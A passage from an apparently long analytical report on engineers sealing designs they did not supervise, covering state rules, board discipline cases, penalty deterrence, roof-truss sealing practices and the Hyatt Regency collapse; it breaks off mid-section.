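NCEES's model rule is slightly wider. It makes the successor responsible for the calculations, code research and design criteria, and excuses the successor only from non-professional work such as drafting. However, its clause on adapting a standard plan to a site does not require an engineer to have sealed that plan. A drafter's stock house design might therefore qualify if the successor redoes all the engineering.

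A North Carolina engineer who revises an unavailable colleague's sealed document may take charge of only the revisions, according to the American Council of Engineering Companies' *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance*. The engineer must clearly identify the changes, then sign, seal and date them.

Utah requires less work from the sealing engineer than Florida does, but it allows engineers to seal designs by a wider range of people. Under section 58-22-603 of the Utah Code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, an engineer may seal plans by an engineer or architect licensed in any state after a "thorough review" for compliance with the law and the standards of the profession. The engineer must make any necessary corrections before the final plans go to a building official or client. The same procedure applies to plans by someone exempt from licensing, but not to plans by someone who needed a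 licence and lacked one. Land surveyors, however, may seal only what they prepared or what someone prepared under a surveyor's supervision.

Some states are hard to place on either side. According to the ABA Forum on Construction Law's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018), a seal in Alabama could mean that the engineer had reviewed another licensee's document closely enough to take responsibility for it. But the same rule allowed engineers to seal only work in their responsible charge, which it defined by NCEES's four conditions.

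Wisconsin has a clearer arrangement for some plans from other states. Under the rule as published by the Wisconsin Legislature (2025), the original professional's seal stays on the plans, and the Wisconsin licensee who files them attaches a separate sealed certificate. The file therefore shows that one person designed the building and another submitted the plans.

Successor engineers are an awkward case for the strict answer. NSPE's guide for engineers, *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), accepts that a new engineer can take over responsible charge after reviewing all the calculations and assembling a complete file, even though that engineer was not there at the conception. NSPE could reply that some engineer was in charge at every stage, which is true of a handover between colleagues but not of a drafter's mail-order plans. It could also argue that a successor who reworks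 everything has gone back to the conception. But an outside reviewer could do the same, so this second reply gives up much of the objection to after-the-fact review.

### The case for taking part from the start

NSPE's position statement contains little argument, but one can build a case for it, partly from the ethics opinions. Designers make the most dangerous choices early. Finished drawings don't show the alternatives the designers rejected or the site facts they relied on. A reviewer whom the client pays only to approve is under pressure to approve. If all this is true, an engineer who first sees the design when it is finished either knows too little to vouch for it or is not free to refuse to seal it.

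In the sprinkler opinion, the panel thought that an engineer should begin by considering the range of hazards and ways to protect against them. Suppose a contractor lays out sprinklers for an ordinary shop, but the tenant plans to store solvents. Every pipe might be the right size for an ordinary shop fire but not for a solvent fire, and a reviewer who checked only the pipes would approve the layout.

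A better reviewer would ask what the tenant plans to store, set her own criteria, and check the layout against them. She can still find an early mistake at the end of the design. Tawresey (2007), in *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, a column for structural engineers, calls peer review a powerful way to find mistakes, but notes that it usually happens after the fact, when corrections are usually more expensive. The added cost gives the client a reason to resist the reviewer's advice, even if the delay does not prevent her from giving it.

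Part of the problem in the utility opinion was that the agency never gave the firm data on the condition of its pipes, so the firm's engineer could not verify the repair methods. One could reply that a reviewer should ask for the data and refuse to seal without it. Supervising engineers also rely on others for facts about a site. The sprinkler opinion recounts a case in which technicians visited sites, took samples and photographs, and brought them back to an engineer who had not gone along. The panel allowed him to certify the results after careful review, though he did supervise the technicians directly.

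Rejected alternatives usually matter less. A beam's strength doesn't depend on what else the designer considered. But an alternative does matter if the designer rejected it because of a hazard she never recorded. Suppose she moved a footing six feet to avoid an old well, and the drawings show the footing but not the well. If the builder asks to move the footing back, she will refuse, while a reviewer who knows only the drawings may agree. Good records would solve this, but a drafter who sells stock plans has little reason to keep them.

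The objection that reviewers face pressure to approve is harder to answer. By the time the reviewer arrives, the client has paid for drawings and wants a permit. In the utility case, the agency was ready to invite bids when it asked for a seal. Defenders of review can fairly respond that supervising engineers face pressure too, since a principal who halts a project may lose the client, and that an owner could pay the reviewer by the hour whether or not the design is approved. But none of the four rules in the table requires this. An engineer could accept a flat fee payable only on approval and still comply with their terms on review, which is a weakness in the permissive answer as states have written it.

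### Recalculation and peer review

The best technical argument that reviewing a finished design can justify a seal relies on independent recalculation. The reviewer calculates the loads and member sizes herself, and only then compares her results with the drawings. *Error Control in Member Design* reports a simulation of this kind of checking for a rafter in a steel portal frame, a common structure for warehouses. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate structural failures due to human error.

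If each check of a design catches 70 percent of the errors that reach it, 100 errors fall to 30 after the first check and 9 after the second. This assumes that the second checker does not share the first one's blind spots. A second check also would not help if both checkers started from the same wrong soil report.

Reading a design without recalculating it, which researchers call overview checking, has less support. In a survey described in *Decision Model for Overview Checking of Engineering Designs*, respondents judged whether a structural design was undersized, correct or oversized. More experienced checkers seemed better at choosing economical designs, but experience did not explain who correctly judged a design to be safe. This weakens the case of an engineer who cites thirty years in practice to defend a quick review.

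Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, studied both methods by surveying practising engineers, and used students' exam answers to study how well people check their own work. They called their data limited and their results preliminary. For *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV*, researchers planted errors in wind calculations for a low building and asked structural engineers to check the calculations. They found that existing models of how error size and checking time affect detection were too simple. This research supports recalculation over reading, but it does not compare engineers who directed a design with engineers who only checked it, which is the comparison the strict answer depends on.

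Formal peer review, which engineers already trust, is good evidence that a late check can find mistakes, but not that the check can replace the engineer who should have directed the work. In a peer review, an owner hires a second engineer to examine the first one's design and report any problems. The original designer normally remains the engineer of record and decides, with the owner, how to respond. When a reviewer seals an unlicensed drafter's plans, she is the only engineer involved and is doing both jobs.

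### Reading a house plan or redoing the engineering

How much these disagreements matter in practice depends on how long a proper review takes. This table uses the two-storey house with a bedroom over the garage as an example. The hours are invented, and a real house could take much more or less time.

| Task | Hours to read the plans | Hours to redo the engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Site facts and loads | 0.25 | 2 |
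| Roof and floor framing | 0.5 | 3 |
| Garage beam and posts | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Wall bracing against wind | 0.25 | 3 |
| Footings | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Corrections and written record | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 14 |

An engineer who spends the 14 hours has more or less designed the structure herself, though she has saved the time needed to draw the house and perhaps to try out layouts. Florida offers a successor engineer roughly this arrangement, and the public seems to lose nothing by it if she also has the authority to change the plans. An engineer who spends two hours has mainly learned what the drafter decided. New York's and Utah's "thorough" review presumably lies in between. The engineer might then recalculate the garage beam, the bracing and the footings, and compare the ordinary framing with the tables in the building code.

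The permissive answer therefore saves engineering time only to the extent that the reviewer does not redo the work. Skipping that work lets her review more designs in a year, but it also creates the risk. Her fee gives some indication of which kind of review the client bought. A flat fee of $400 works out to $200 an hour if she only reads the plans, but less than $30 an hour if she redoes the engineering.

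## How boards discover, prove and punish plan stamping

A licensing board rarely knows what an engineer charges for a seal or how long she spends on a set of plans. Sealed drawings go to clients and building departments, and the board normally sees them only after someone complains. In the flat-fee example, hardly anyone has a reason to complain, because the drafter and the engineer both earn money, the buyer wants a permit, and the plans reviewer sees a genuine seal.

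### Who complains

In several published cases, the board's own staff filed the formal complaint. In July 1971 Donald Cohen, a Milwaukee engineer, filed sealed plans for a Knights of Columbus clubhouse with the state department that approved building plans. The secretary of Wisconsin's examining board then accused him of sealing plans that another licensed engineer, Clay Ashton, had prepared, according to the case file in the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing's *Access to the Public Records of the Reports of Decisions*. In North Carolina in 1986, the board's lawyer filed the complaint against Bruce Novelen, an engineer who had sealed plans for a waterline. Neither file records how the staff learned of the plans.

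Clients complain too, but usually because they did not get what they paid for. All Saints Catholic Church complained to the Arkansas board that it had paid an engineering firm $2,000 and received nothing it could use, according to a summary by Grant Grigg, the board's chief investigator. Plan stampers' clients have less reason to complain, because they pay for sealed drawings that the city will accept and usually get them.

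Boards also learn about misconduct from each other. Many engineers hold licences in several states, and one state's order can be grounds for discipline in the others. Wisconsin reprimanded Novelen because North Carolina had already done so. Oklahoma's *Proposed Letters of Caution* (2024) shows the same process on a larger scale, listing engineers and firms that Louisiana, New Mexico, Oregon, North Carolina and Kentucky had disciplined within the previous few months. This process extends penalties to other states, but it doesn't help boards find the original misconduct.

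### What an investigator asks for

If someone complained about the flat-fee engineer, an investigator would probably begin with the calculations. An engineer who designed a garage beam should have a file showing the load, the span and the sizes she considered. A plan stamper has no file, or only a printout from the drafter's software.

The engineer could produce calculations after the complaint arrives, so the investigator would also want her correspondence. Emails show when she first received the drawings and whether she asked for changes. If she received the finished set at 1:10 p.m. and returned it sealed at 1:40, her calculations would be weak evidence that she supervised the design. Invoices show who paid her and on what basis. A flat fee from the drafter suggests that she was working for the person she was supposed to supervise.

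The investigator can then interview the engineer about the design. Florida's rule, described earlier, makes this a formal test, but other boards can also ask an engineer to explain a choice of beam. Not understanding the method can be a separate charge. Michael Gardina, an engineer in Charlotte, had sealed inadequate design plans and work he did not supervise, according to *Disciplinary & Administrative Actions* (2024), a list from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Another jurisdiction had also disciplined him for knowing too little about the software behind a design in post-tensioned concrete, which builders strengthen by tightening steel cables inside it. An engineer who cannot explain how a program reached its answer has trouble claiming to have directed the work.

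A board usually has to prove that the engineer did not supervise the work, which is difficult because missing supervision leaves little evidence. North Carolina's 2024 rule makes this easier by requiring the engineer to show her control of the work with records. Elsewhere, an engineer can say that she discussed everything with the drafter by telephone, and the drafter, who also has something to lose, may agree.

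### An architect, a draftsman and a church

The Oklahoma Board of Governors of the Licensed Architects, Landscape Architects, and Registered Interior Designers' *Final Agency Order* (2021) shows how a board handles conflicting evidence.

In April 2015 a contractor hired J.R. Donelson's firm to provide engineering services for a prefabricated steel church in the town of Mounds. Donelson had a degree in architecture but no licence as an architect or an engineer. He drew the plans with input from Charles Howard, a licensed engineer who worked for the firm, and Howard sealed them. Donelson wrongly decided that the building did not need an architect's seal, and in mid-September the state fire marshal stopped construction and asked for architectural plans.

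Donelson turned to David Butler, an architect who worked alone. Butler marked up a set of prints, rearranged the sheets, added notes and checked the code requirements, and Donelson redrew the plans. Butler spent six or seven hours on the work, and Donelson spent 23 or 24. Butler sealed the redrawn plans, which went to the fire marshal around September 25, about ten days after the stop-work order. The marshal approved the application, with exceptions, a month later.

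Butler had done much more than the flat-fee engineer, and he told the board he believed he had exercised responsible control. The prosecutor had to show only that a violation was more likely than not. His exhibits included both sets of drawings, letters, emails, permit applications and a staff list from Donelson's firm. He also had a transcript of the state's engineering board hearing a case against the firm in 2016.

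Butler testified that he had hired Donelson as a draftsman, which would have made Donelson his subordinate. But one particularly damaging letter to Donelson's firm, dated September 2, 2015, showed that Butler had agreed to design and draft the church's plans for the firm, so Donelson was his client. Under Oklahoma's rules, an architect could seal work by employees or professional consultants, and the board held that Donelson could not be a consultant because he had no licence.

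The board also found that Butler knew too little about the project. He had not visited the site before sealing the plans or reviewed its conditions. He had relied on Donelson's knowledge instead of independently checking the engineering plans and the building manufacturer's plans. The board did not identify an error in the plans.

The business relationship was much the easier of these two grounds to prove. It took a letter and a staff list, while the other ground required the board to judge how much knowledge is enough. If Butler had put Donelson on his payroll for two weeks and done the same six hours of work, the board would have had only the harder ground. The court in Reilly's case also relied on a missing document, so both cases are better evidence of what boards can prove than of how much engineering or architectural work a seal requires.

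The case was also slow. The board served its notice of complaint in May 2021 and heard the case that June, more than five and a half years after Butler sealed the plans. Someone selling 500 seals a year could have sold about 2,800 in that time.

### Why licensees settle

Many cases never reach a hearing like Butler's. Novelen's file, also published by the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing, shows two ways a board can avoid one. In September 1986 North Carolina's board notified Novelen that it had enough evidence to act. Unless he requested a hearing within 20 days, it would reprimand him and fine him $300, and no court could review the decision. On October 9 the board imposed that penalty by order.

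Wisconsin, where Novelen also held a licence, then offered him a written settlement called a stipulation. By signing, he admitted the facts and gave up his rights to a hearing, to call and cross-examine witnesses, and to ask for a rehearing. At a hearing, the state would have had to prove its case by "clear, satisfactory and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the one Oklahoma later applied to Butler. In return, Wisconsin ended its investigation without a formal complaint, and his only penalty was another reprimand.

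Settling often makes sense for the engineer. A lawyer could easily charge more than $300, or even $5,000, to contest the case. In Florida, a disciplined engineer must also pay what the board spent on the investigation and prosecution, so a longer case can cost more. Florida treats accepting responsibility as grounds for a lighter penalty and refusing to accept it as grounds for a heavier one. The board can also settle on terms outside its normal penalty range.

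A settlement also benefits the board. Its volunteers and small staff may have dozens of other cases, and settling removes the risk of losing this one. But the public learns less, because a settlement normally records that the engineer sealed work he did not supervise and omits the details that would show how much supervision is required. An engineer who wants to know whether six hours of review is enough will learn more from Butler's hearing than from Novelen's two reprimands.

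### Penalties from 1972 to 2026

The table lists six orders from four states. The two most recent Oklahoma penalties come from *Enforcement & Compliance*, the architects' board's list of disciplinary actions.

| Year | Licensee and state | What the licensee sealed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Donald Cohen, Wisconsin | Plans for a clubhouse | Severe reprimand |
| 1986 | Bruce Novelen, North Carolina | Plans for a waterline | Reprimand and $300 fine |
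| 1987 or later | Bruce Novelen, Wisconsin | The same waterline plans | Reprimand |
| 2021 | David Butler, Oklahoma | Plans for a church | $2,500 fine |
| 2024 | Ashley Bice, Arkansas | Plans that were not his own work | $5,000 fine, six months' probation, ethics course |
| 2026 | Bill Berry, Oklahoma | Plans by someone who was neither his employee nor his consultant | $2,500 fine |

None of these orders suspended or revoked a licence. Wisconsin's board had asked for revocation in its complaint against Cohen. It concluded that his conduct was legal grounds for revocation but decided, without giving a reason, that revocation was not in the public interest. Its findings were also milder than its complaint, which alleged that Ashton had prepared the plans. The board found only that Cohen had not prepared or directed them "in their entirety". He may have done part of the work, and if Ashton did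 the rest, licensed engineers designed all of it.

Arkansas law, as Grigg quotes it, lets an engineer seal work that he has "completely checked". Bice could therefore have defended himself by showing that he had checked everything, even if he took no part in the design. After a hearing, the board found that he had broken this provision. The law gives some support to the view that an engineer may seal a finished design after reviewing it, but the board still punishes an engineer who has not checked the work completely.

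Fines have risen since 1986, but part of the rise is inflation. Prices have roughly tripled, so Novelen's $300 fine would be about $900 today. Some states also limit how much a board can fine. Kentucky's statute capped a fine on a licensee at $1,000, according to the 2018 text in Justia's *Grounds for denial of licensure and for disciplinary action*. Oklahoma's architects' board could fine Butler up to $100 for each day the violation continued, plus legal costs.

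Between 2021 and 2026, Oklahoma's architects' board fined six people $1,500 to $2,500 each for not completing their continuing education on time. The $2,500 fine for sealing plans that someone else controlled equalled the highest of these. People who practised without a licence paid up to $40,000, although the largest of those fines involved fake stamps or violations of earlier orders.

### Florida's penalty range

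Florida publishes its normal penalties in advance. Rule 61G15-19.004, *Disciplinary Guidelines; Range of Penalties; Aggravating and Mitigating Circumstances* (2025), has a separate entry for sealing documents that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised. It also covers engineers who let someone else apply their seal.

| Violation | Lightest normal penalty | Heaviest normal penalty |
|---|---|---|
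| First | Reprimand, $1,000 fine per count, two years' probation with plans review, basic ethics course | $2,500 fine, one-year suspension, then two years' probation |
| Second | Reprimand, $2,500 fine per count, two-year suspension, then two years' probation, intermediate ethics course | $5,000 fine per count, five-year suspension, then five years' probation |
| Third or later | $5,000 fine and permanent revocation | The same |

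A first offender can expect to keep working, but a second offender normally loses at least two years of practice. The board can go above or below the range on clear and convincing evidence of aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Aggravating circumstances include earlier discipline and a failure to stop the violation. Mitigating ones include a clean record, the length of the engineer's career and the penalty's effect on his livelihood.

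Florida can punish a first case of negligence more severely than plan stamping, with a normal maximum of a two-year suspension followed by five years' probation. This makes some sense, because a plan stamper may have sealed a sound design. But the case for leniency is weaker when one engineer seals many designs, since nobody knows how many of them are sound.

During probation, a consultant picks three sets of plans to review from a list of everything the engineer has prepared, first at six months and again at 18 months. If the first three sets pass, the board may cancel the later review. The review tests whether the engineering is adequate, so an engineer could pass by stamping the work of a competent drafter. But the list also shows the board how much work the engineer seals, which it would not ordinarily know, though the board may not have required the list for that purpose.

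### How engineers lose their licences

When boards revoke a licence, it is often because the engineer has defied the board. Kentucky's board for engineers and land surveyors recorded four revocations in 2025, according to its *What's New*. Three came after licensees violated consent decrees, which are settlements they had accepted. In Arkansas, the engineer whom All Saints Catholic Church complained about initially received $6,000 in fines and a four-month suspension. The board revoked his licence in November 2023 after he violated an order restricting his structural work.

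*Case Study* (Ellis, 2025), written by an engineer for a company that sells continuing-education courses, describes an unnamed engineer whom several states disciplined for sealing work he did not supervise. Ellis reports that North Carolina reprimanded him, fined him $5,000 and required an ethics course, on charges that included using a facsimile signature and certifying architectural drawings without an architect's licence. In Kentucky, he had certified work on two projects he did not supervise and helped two unlicensed firms to practise. He stopped cooperating with the Kentucky investigation and skipped his hearings, and the board revoked his licence by default in July 2024.

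Ellis's report that Oregon permanently revoked his licence is doubtful. The article's summary of Oregon's case lists a failure to supervise plans among the violations, but according to the commentary, Oregon cited no new technical violations and acted because he had concealed earlier discipline. The Oklahoma list of cautions records a May 2024 Oregon order fining an engineer $1,000 for failing to report discipline. If this was the same engineer, Oregon's penalty was much lighter than Ellis reports, unless the state issued another order later that year.

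Even on Ellis's account, the Kentucky revocation came after the engineer ignored the board. An engineer who replies to letters, admits the violation and pays the fine has a good chance of keeping his licence. A commercial plan stamper could therefore treat an occasional fine as a business expense.

### What the enforcement figures show

Kentucky's board published unusually clear figures for 2025. It began the year with 96 open investigations, opened 87 more, closed 86 and ended with 97. Of the new cases, 61 concerned engineering, 25 concerned surveying and one concerned both. The board counted 92 resolutions because some cases had more than one outcome. Nine involved no disciplinary action, and 56 were written warnings, which Kentucky does not count as discipline. Another 13 were reprimands, fines, probation or similar penalties, three were suspensions and four were revocations.

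About six in ten resolutions in Kentucky were warnings. The state does not break the figures down by offence, and some of the warnings may have gone to engineers who had sealed work they had not supervised.

| Board | Period | Cases | Cases of unsupervised sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky engineers and surveyors | 2025 | 87 files opened, 92 resolutions | Not reported |
| Arkansas engineers and surveyors | May 2023 to April 2024 | 4 disciplinary actions | 1 |
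| Oklahoma architects, landscape architects and interior designers | June 2021 to September 2026 | 25 disciplinary actions | 2 |

The Arkansas board took no disciplinary action during the first six of the 12 months in the table. Bice's case was one of only four that year, so its share of the total tells us little. Oklahoma's two cases are 8 percent of a somewhat larger total. None of the three boards gives a count of licensees with its figures, so the figures do not show what share of engineers or architects are disciplined in a year.

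Even a count of licensees would not be enough to estimate how common plan stamping is, because no one counts the plans that are sealed without supervision. Two disciplined licensees in five years could mean that Oklahoma had two offenders and caught both, or that it had 200 and caught 1 percent.

The cases that boards see are probably unusual. In Butler's case, the fire marshal had stopped a construction site, and a contractor, an engineer and an architect were writing emails and checking the rules to get it moving again. If the same church had needed only an engineer's seal, Howard's seal would have been enough, and the architects' board would probably never have heard of the project. A smooth arrangement between a prolific drafter and a quiet engineer produces no such dispute. The published orders therefore probably make one-off favours look more common, relative to steady stamping businesses,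 than they are.

The violations boards find also depend on which ones they look for. Florida audits whether engineers have completed their continuing education, and its penalty guidelines have many separate entries for engineers who haven't. An audit finds offenders even when nobody complains. But the same guidelines provide for checking sealed designs only after the board has disciplined an engineer. Oklahoma punished three times as many people for late courses as for improper seals, which may reflect how easily a board can check course records more than how often each violation occurs.

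### Whether the penalties deter plan stamping

Suppose an engineer earns $100,000 a year by sealing 500 plans at $200 each. If the board caught her every year and fined her $5,000 each time, she would lose the fees from 25 plans and keep $95,000. With the same fine, better detection could not reduce her profit any further, because the example already assumes she is always caught.

Now suppose that discipline also costs her a licence worth $500,000, meaning the extra income it would bring her over the rest of her career. Let *G* be her yearly gain from plan stamping, *F* the fine, *L* the value of the licence and *p* the chance of discipline in a given year. The penalty outweighs the gain if

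*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *G*

With these numbers, *p* must exceed $100,000 ÷ $505,000, or about 20 percent. If *p* were actually 10 percent, she could expect to continue for about ten years and collect roughly $1 million in fees before losing her licence.

This assumes that every disciplined engineer loses her licence, but none of the six orders in the table of penalties had that result. If one case in ten ended in revocation, the average penalty would be $5,000 plus a tenth of $500,000, or $55,000, which is less than one year's fees. She would profit on average even if the board caught her every year until it revoked her licence. If she were certain to be caught, about one case in five would have to end in revocation for the average penalty to exceed her gain.

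Sealing more plans brings her more fees but also gives people more opportunities to complain. The last column below assumes that each plan has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to discipline, and that discipline always costs $505,000.

| Plans per year | Fees | Yearly chance needed to deter | Actual yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | 4% | 5% |
| 500 | $100,000 | 20% | 22% |
| 2,000 | $400,000 | 79% | 63% |
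| 3,000 | $600,000 | Impossible | 78% |

In this example, the threat of discipline deters an engineer who seals 100 or 500 plans but not one who seals 2,000. As an engineer seals more plans, her chance of discipline levels off near 100 percent, but her income keeps rising. At 3,000 plans, one year's fees are worth more than the licence.

Fining engineers for each document would avoid this problem. At Florida's minimum of $1,000 per count, 500 counts would cost $500,000, and the fine would grow in step with the fees. The yearly chance of discipline would need to exceed 20 percent at any volume, even without a revocation. Florida has brought hundreds of counts in a forgery case. But the board would have to find all 500 plans, and the cases against Cohen, Novelen and Butler each concerned one project. If a board investigates only the plans in the complaint, the total fine will still be small.

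Real detection rates are unknown. Oklahoma's architects' board disciplined two people for improper seals in a little over five years, or about 0.4 a year. At that rate, each offender would face a 20 percent yearly chance of discipline only if the state had about two active offenders at a time, which is possible if very few architects lend their seals. If there were 20 active offenders, the yearly chance would be about 2 percent.

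The example treats all the fees as gain, which exaggerates the temptation. If the engineer spends half an hour on each of 500 plans, she gives up 250 hours of honest work, which would have earned her $37,500 at $150 an hour. Plan stamping therefore adds only $62,500 to her income, and a 12 percent chance of discipline would deter her. But an engineer two years from retirement may have a licence worth $50,000 rather than $500,000. A year of stamping is then worth more to her than what the board could take away.

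Discipline in one state can also lead to discipline in others, drive away legitimate clients and bring legal bills. Many engineers refuse to sell their seals because they think it is wrong, and would refuse even if there were no fine. This may explain much of the compliance that boards see, so it would be a mistake to credit all of it to penalties.

The largest omission is civil liability. If the garage beam sags or collapses, the owner can sue the engineer whose seal is on the drawings, even if the board never hears of it. If one sealed plan in 2,000 leads to a $400,000 judgment, the average cost is $200 per plan, enough to wipe out the entire fee. Unlike the threat of losing a licence, the total expected cost of these judgments keeps growing as she seals more plans.

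Lawsuits also have weaknesses as a deterrent. Insurance may pay the judgment, or the engineer may have too little money to pay it. A weak beam can stand for decades before an unusually heavy load reveals the mistake, and by then she may have retired or the deadline to sue may have passed. Most importantly, owners generally sue over damage, so an engineer who seals a careful drafter's plans without supervising the work may face few claims. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives her a reason to avoid bad drafters but only a weak reason to take charge of the work.

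## Sealing in large numbers before AI

Some engineers who design roof trusses, the factory-made frames that hold up the roofs of many American houses, seem to seal tens of thousands of designs a year. Florida's board has written rules for them. Other licensed professionals seal plans for rooftop solar panels on houses they have never visited, or certify to New York City that buildings they designed meet the code. These are the closest precedents for sealing AI-generated designs, because one person is responsible for many similar documents that few other people check.

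### How a roof truss gets its seal

A roof truss is a frame of lumber, usually triangular, with toothed steel plates pressed into its joints. Truss plants build them to order, and most have no engineer. In *Truss design misconceptions*, a 2014 post on an engineering forum, a man who started in a truss plant in 1984 explains that people like him design the trusses. He has a high school diploma, long experience, and software from the company that sells the plant its steel plates. About 95 percent of the work at his rural plant has no engineer's seal.

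When a building official does want a seal, the plant often asks the plate company's engineers. MiTek's *Open Letter to Our Valued Customers* (2025) describes how one such company handles a request:

1. A technician at the plant enters the design parameters, and MiTek's software produces a preliminary truss design, which the plant also uses to quote a price.
2. The technician activates a "Send" program, which transmits the parameters to MiTek but leaves the preliminary design behind.
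3. MiTek's computer loads the parameters automatically, and its engineers run the design again "from scratch" with lumber and plate values that they control.
4. A MiTek engineer seals the new design.

Scott Miller, who wrote the letter, is MiTek's vice president for engineering in North America. He worries that a careless description of this process could get a plant charged with unlicensed practice, or one of his engineers charged with plan stamping. He argues that the engineers seal their own design, never the technician's.

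This is a reasonable legal argument, and the second run has some practical value, because a technician cannot get a weak truss past MiTek by changing the lumber strength in his own copy of the software. But the second run uses the same inputs and presumably the same method, so it mostly repeats the first. If the technician enters a snow load of 30 pounds per square foot where drifting snow will load the roof to 60, both computers will size the truss for 30.

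Anecdotal evidence suggests that some engineers seal very large numbers of designs. People who know the work describe engineers reviewing hundreds of truss designs a day, sometimes 300 to 500. At that rate, an engineer would spend 58 to 96 seconds on each design in an eight-hour day and review 67,500 to 112,500 designs over 225 working days. One engineering firm recalls turning down a truss manufacturer that offered $20 a job to seal its calculations. *Component Review*, from the supplier Simpson Strong-Tie, promises sealed drawings within 12 business hours.

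Computers have helped produce sealed truss drawings for more than 50 years. According to a history in the trade journal SBC Magazine, in 1972 Gang Nail Systems introduced "Auto Plot", a program that generated a sealed drawing so that customers would get their engineering sooner.

MiTek's *Auto Reseal of Truss Design Drawings* (2024) describes a current service that needs even less of the engineer's time. It is for builders who repeat the same house on a new lot, and it covers only trusses that MiTek has already designed and sealed. The customer enters the new address and receives freshly sealed drawings within minutes. If the building code has changed since the original sealing, the system emails an engineer. Otherwise, apparently, no engineer looks at the request. The instructions mention no check that the new lot has the same snow and wind loads as the old one, so the customer seems to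 be responsible for that. This differs from plan stamping because an engineer did design the trusses, but she may not know that her seal is now on drawings for a second house.

### Who checks the rest of the roof

A truss engineer can work this fast partly because the seal certifies only that one truss will carry the loads listed on its drawing. In a signed seal sheet for a project in Puyallup, Washington, Powell (2024) accepts responsibility "solely for the truss components shown" and leaves the building's designer to determine whether the truss suits the building.

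The parts are also standard. Lumber is graded, and factory-made plates have known strengths. The software has done the same kind of calculation for a great many roofs, which gives engineers and plants many chances to notice its mistakes. The roof also tolerates some errors, since ordinary trusses stand close together and the sheathing transfers part of a weak truss's load to its neighbours.

On a building with an engineer of record, the truss engineer is a delegated engineer, who designs and seals one component to the engineer of record's written requirements. The Florida Administrative Code's *Delegation of Engineering Documents* (2024) requires the delegated engineer to work out from those requirements what engineering the job includes, and to comply with them. If something in the project conflicts with the requirements, she must contact the engineer of record promptly. She must also seal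 her drawings and calculations and send them to the engineer of record for review. She may submit computer printouts in place of hand calculations if she also supplies the assumptions, inputs and outputs needed to evaluate them.

Florida has a separate rule for trusses, *Design of Structures Utilizing Prefabricated Wood Trusses*, in the Florida Administrative Code. In the version that took effect in 2003, a "truss design engineer" designs individual trusses. A "truss system engineer" also designs the bracing, spacing and connections, and must provide a plan showing where every truss goes. Either engineer may seal one cover sheet that lists all the drawings instead of sealing each drawing.

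Two trade associations explained the new rule to manufacturers in SBC Magazine's *TPI/WTCA Letter on FBPE Implementation* (2003). They said the cover sheet would free engineers from "endless stamping" and leave them more time for design. They also took credit for eliminating a proposed requirement to seal a truss placement plan, which would have raised costs. They assured members that the industry could carry on as before, and that a truss system engineer was necessary only if the engineer of record wanted one.

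Another article in SBC Magazine argues that truss engineers cannot legally seal placement plans, which manufacturers draw by interpreting the building designer's documents. The rule against plan stamping therefore gives the industry a reason to leave roof layouts unsealed. The missing seal matters little if an engineer of record reviews the layout, but many ordinary houses don't have one. The industry's standard then leaves the remaining work to a "building designer", who can be the owner or an unlicensed drafter.

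Brent Maxfield, a structural engineer, objects to this arrangement in *Improving the Practice of Residential Wood Truss Roof Systems*. He says the stamp on each truss drawing "gives a false sense of security". The technicians usually calculate the loads, including snowdrifts, and sometimes rearrange the trusses to save money, though they are not qualified to judge how this affects the building.

Maxfield's evidence comes from a house he worked on for a close relative. While reviewing the sealed truss drawings, he noticed that the members inside a girder truss, which supports other trusses, carried too little load. The manufacturer told him the design was right and an engineer had stamped it. After an argument, the manufacturer let Maxfield speak to that engineer, who quickly saw that the technician had chosen the wrong type of connecting truss, so the load reached the girder in the wrong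 place. The plant then built one of the girders incorrectly, and the same engineer sealed a repair that did not work. The engineer told Maxfield that the manufacturer had described the problem to him differently.

In both cases the engineer made the error because he lacked correct information, and he did competent work once he had it. A faster or better calculation would not have supplied that information. Two errors on one house don't show how often sealed trusses are wrong, and most houses don't get a reviewer as careful as Maxfield.

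The two-storey house with a bedroom over the garage could have a similar problem. Suppose the engineer sized the garage beam assuming the roof trusses would rest on the side walls, but the truss technician finds it cheaper to turn them so they rest on the front wall, above the garage door. If the trusses span 24 feet and the roof load is 50 pounds per square foot, the front wall carries 600 pounds per foot from the roof. Over a 16-foot door, that adds 9,600 pounds that the engineer didn't count. The trusses are strong enough and their drawings have valid seals, but the beam is overloaded. Only someone who compares the truss layout with the structural drawings will notice.

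Maxfield wants every truss manufacturer to employ engineers who calculate the loads and seal the whole roof system, as he says the steel joist industry does. He does not expect this soon, so he advises building designers to hire another engineer for the system or to charge enough to do the work themselves. An article in STRUCTURE magazine suggests that manufacturers have not volunteered because customers pay them for the volume of trusses they deliver and nothing extra for the engineering.

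### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, about a year after it opened. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), by the federal investigators Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, lists 113 dead and 186 injured. Later accounts give 114 deaths. The collapse led to a leading disciplinary case on what a seal covers when an engineer leaves a detail to a fabricator, the company that makes the steel parts.

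The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the approved drawings, each steel rod ran from the roof down through both walkways, with a nut under each walkway's beam. The nut under the upper beam held up only the upper walkway. The fabricator found this impractical to build and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower one. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the upper connections had to support both.

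If each walkway puts a load *P* on a connection, the upper connection would have carried *P* in the original design and had to carry 2*P* after the change. According to Marshall and colleagues, the original connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength the city's code required. Doubling the load cut this to about 30 percent. The original design therefore also violated the code, although the investigators concluded that it would have held the people on the walkways that evening.

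Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, and Daniel Duncan, an engineer at his firm, ran the project day to day. Hoke (2007), the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), reports that Gillum said he was responsible for about ten associate engineers, each supervising six or seven projects. He could not personally oversee every part of 60 or 70 designs. In a 40-hour week, he would have had between 34 and 40 minutes for each design.

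Several people handled the connection without calculating its strength:

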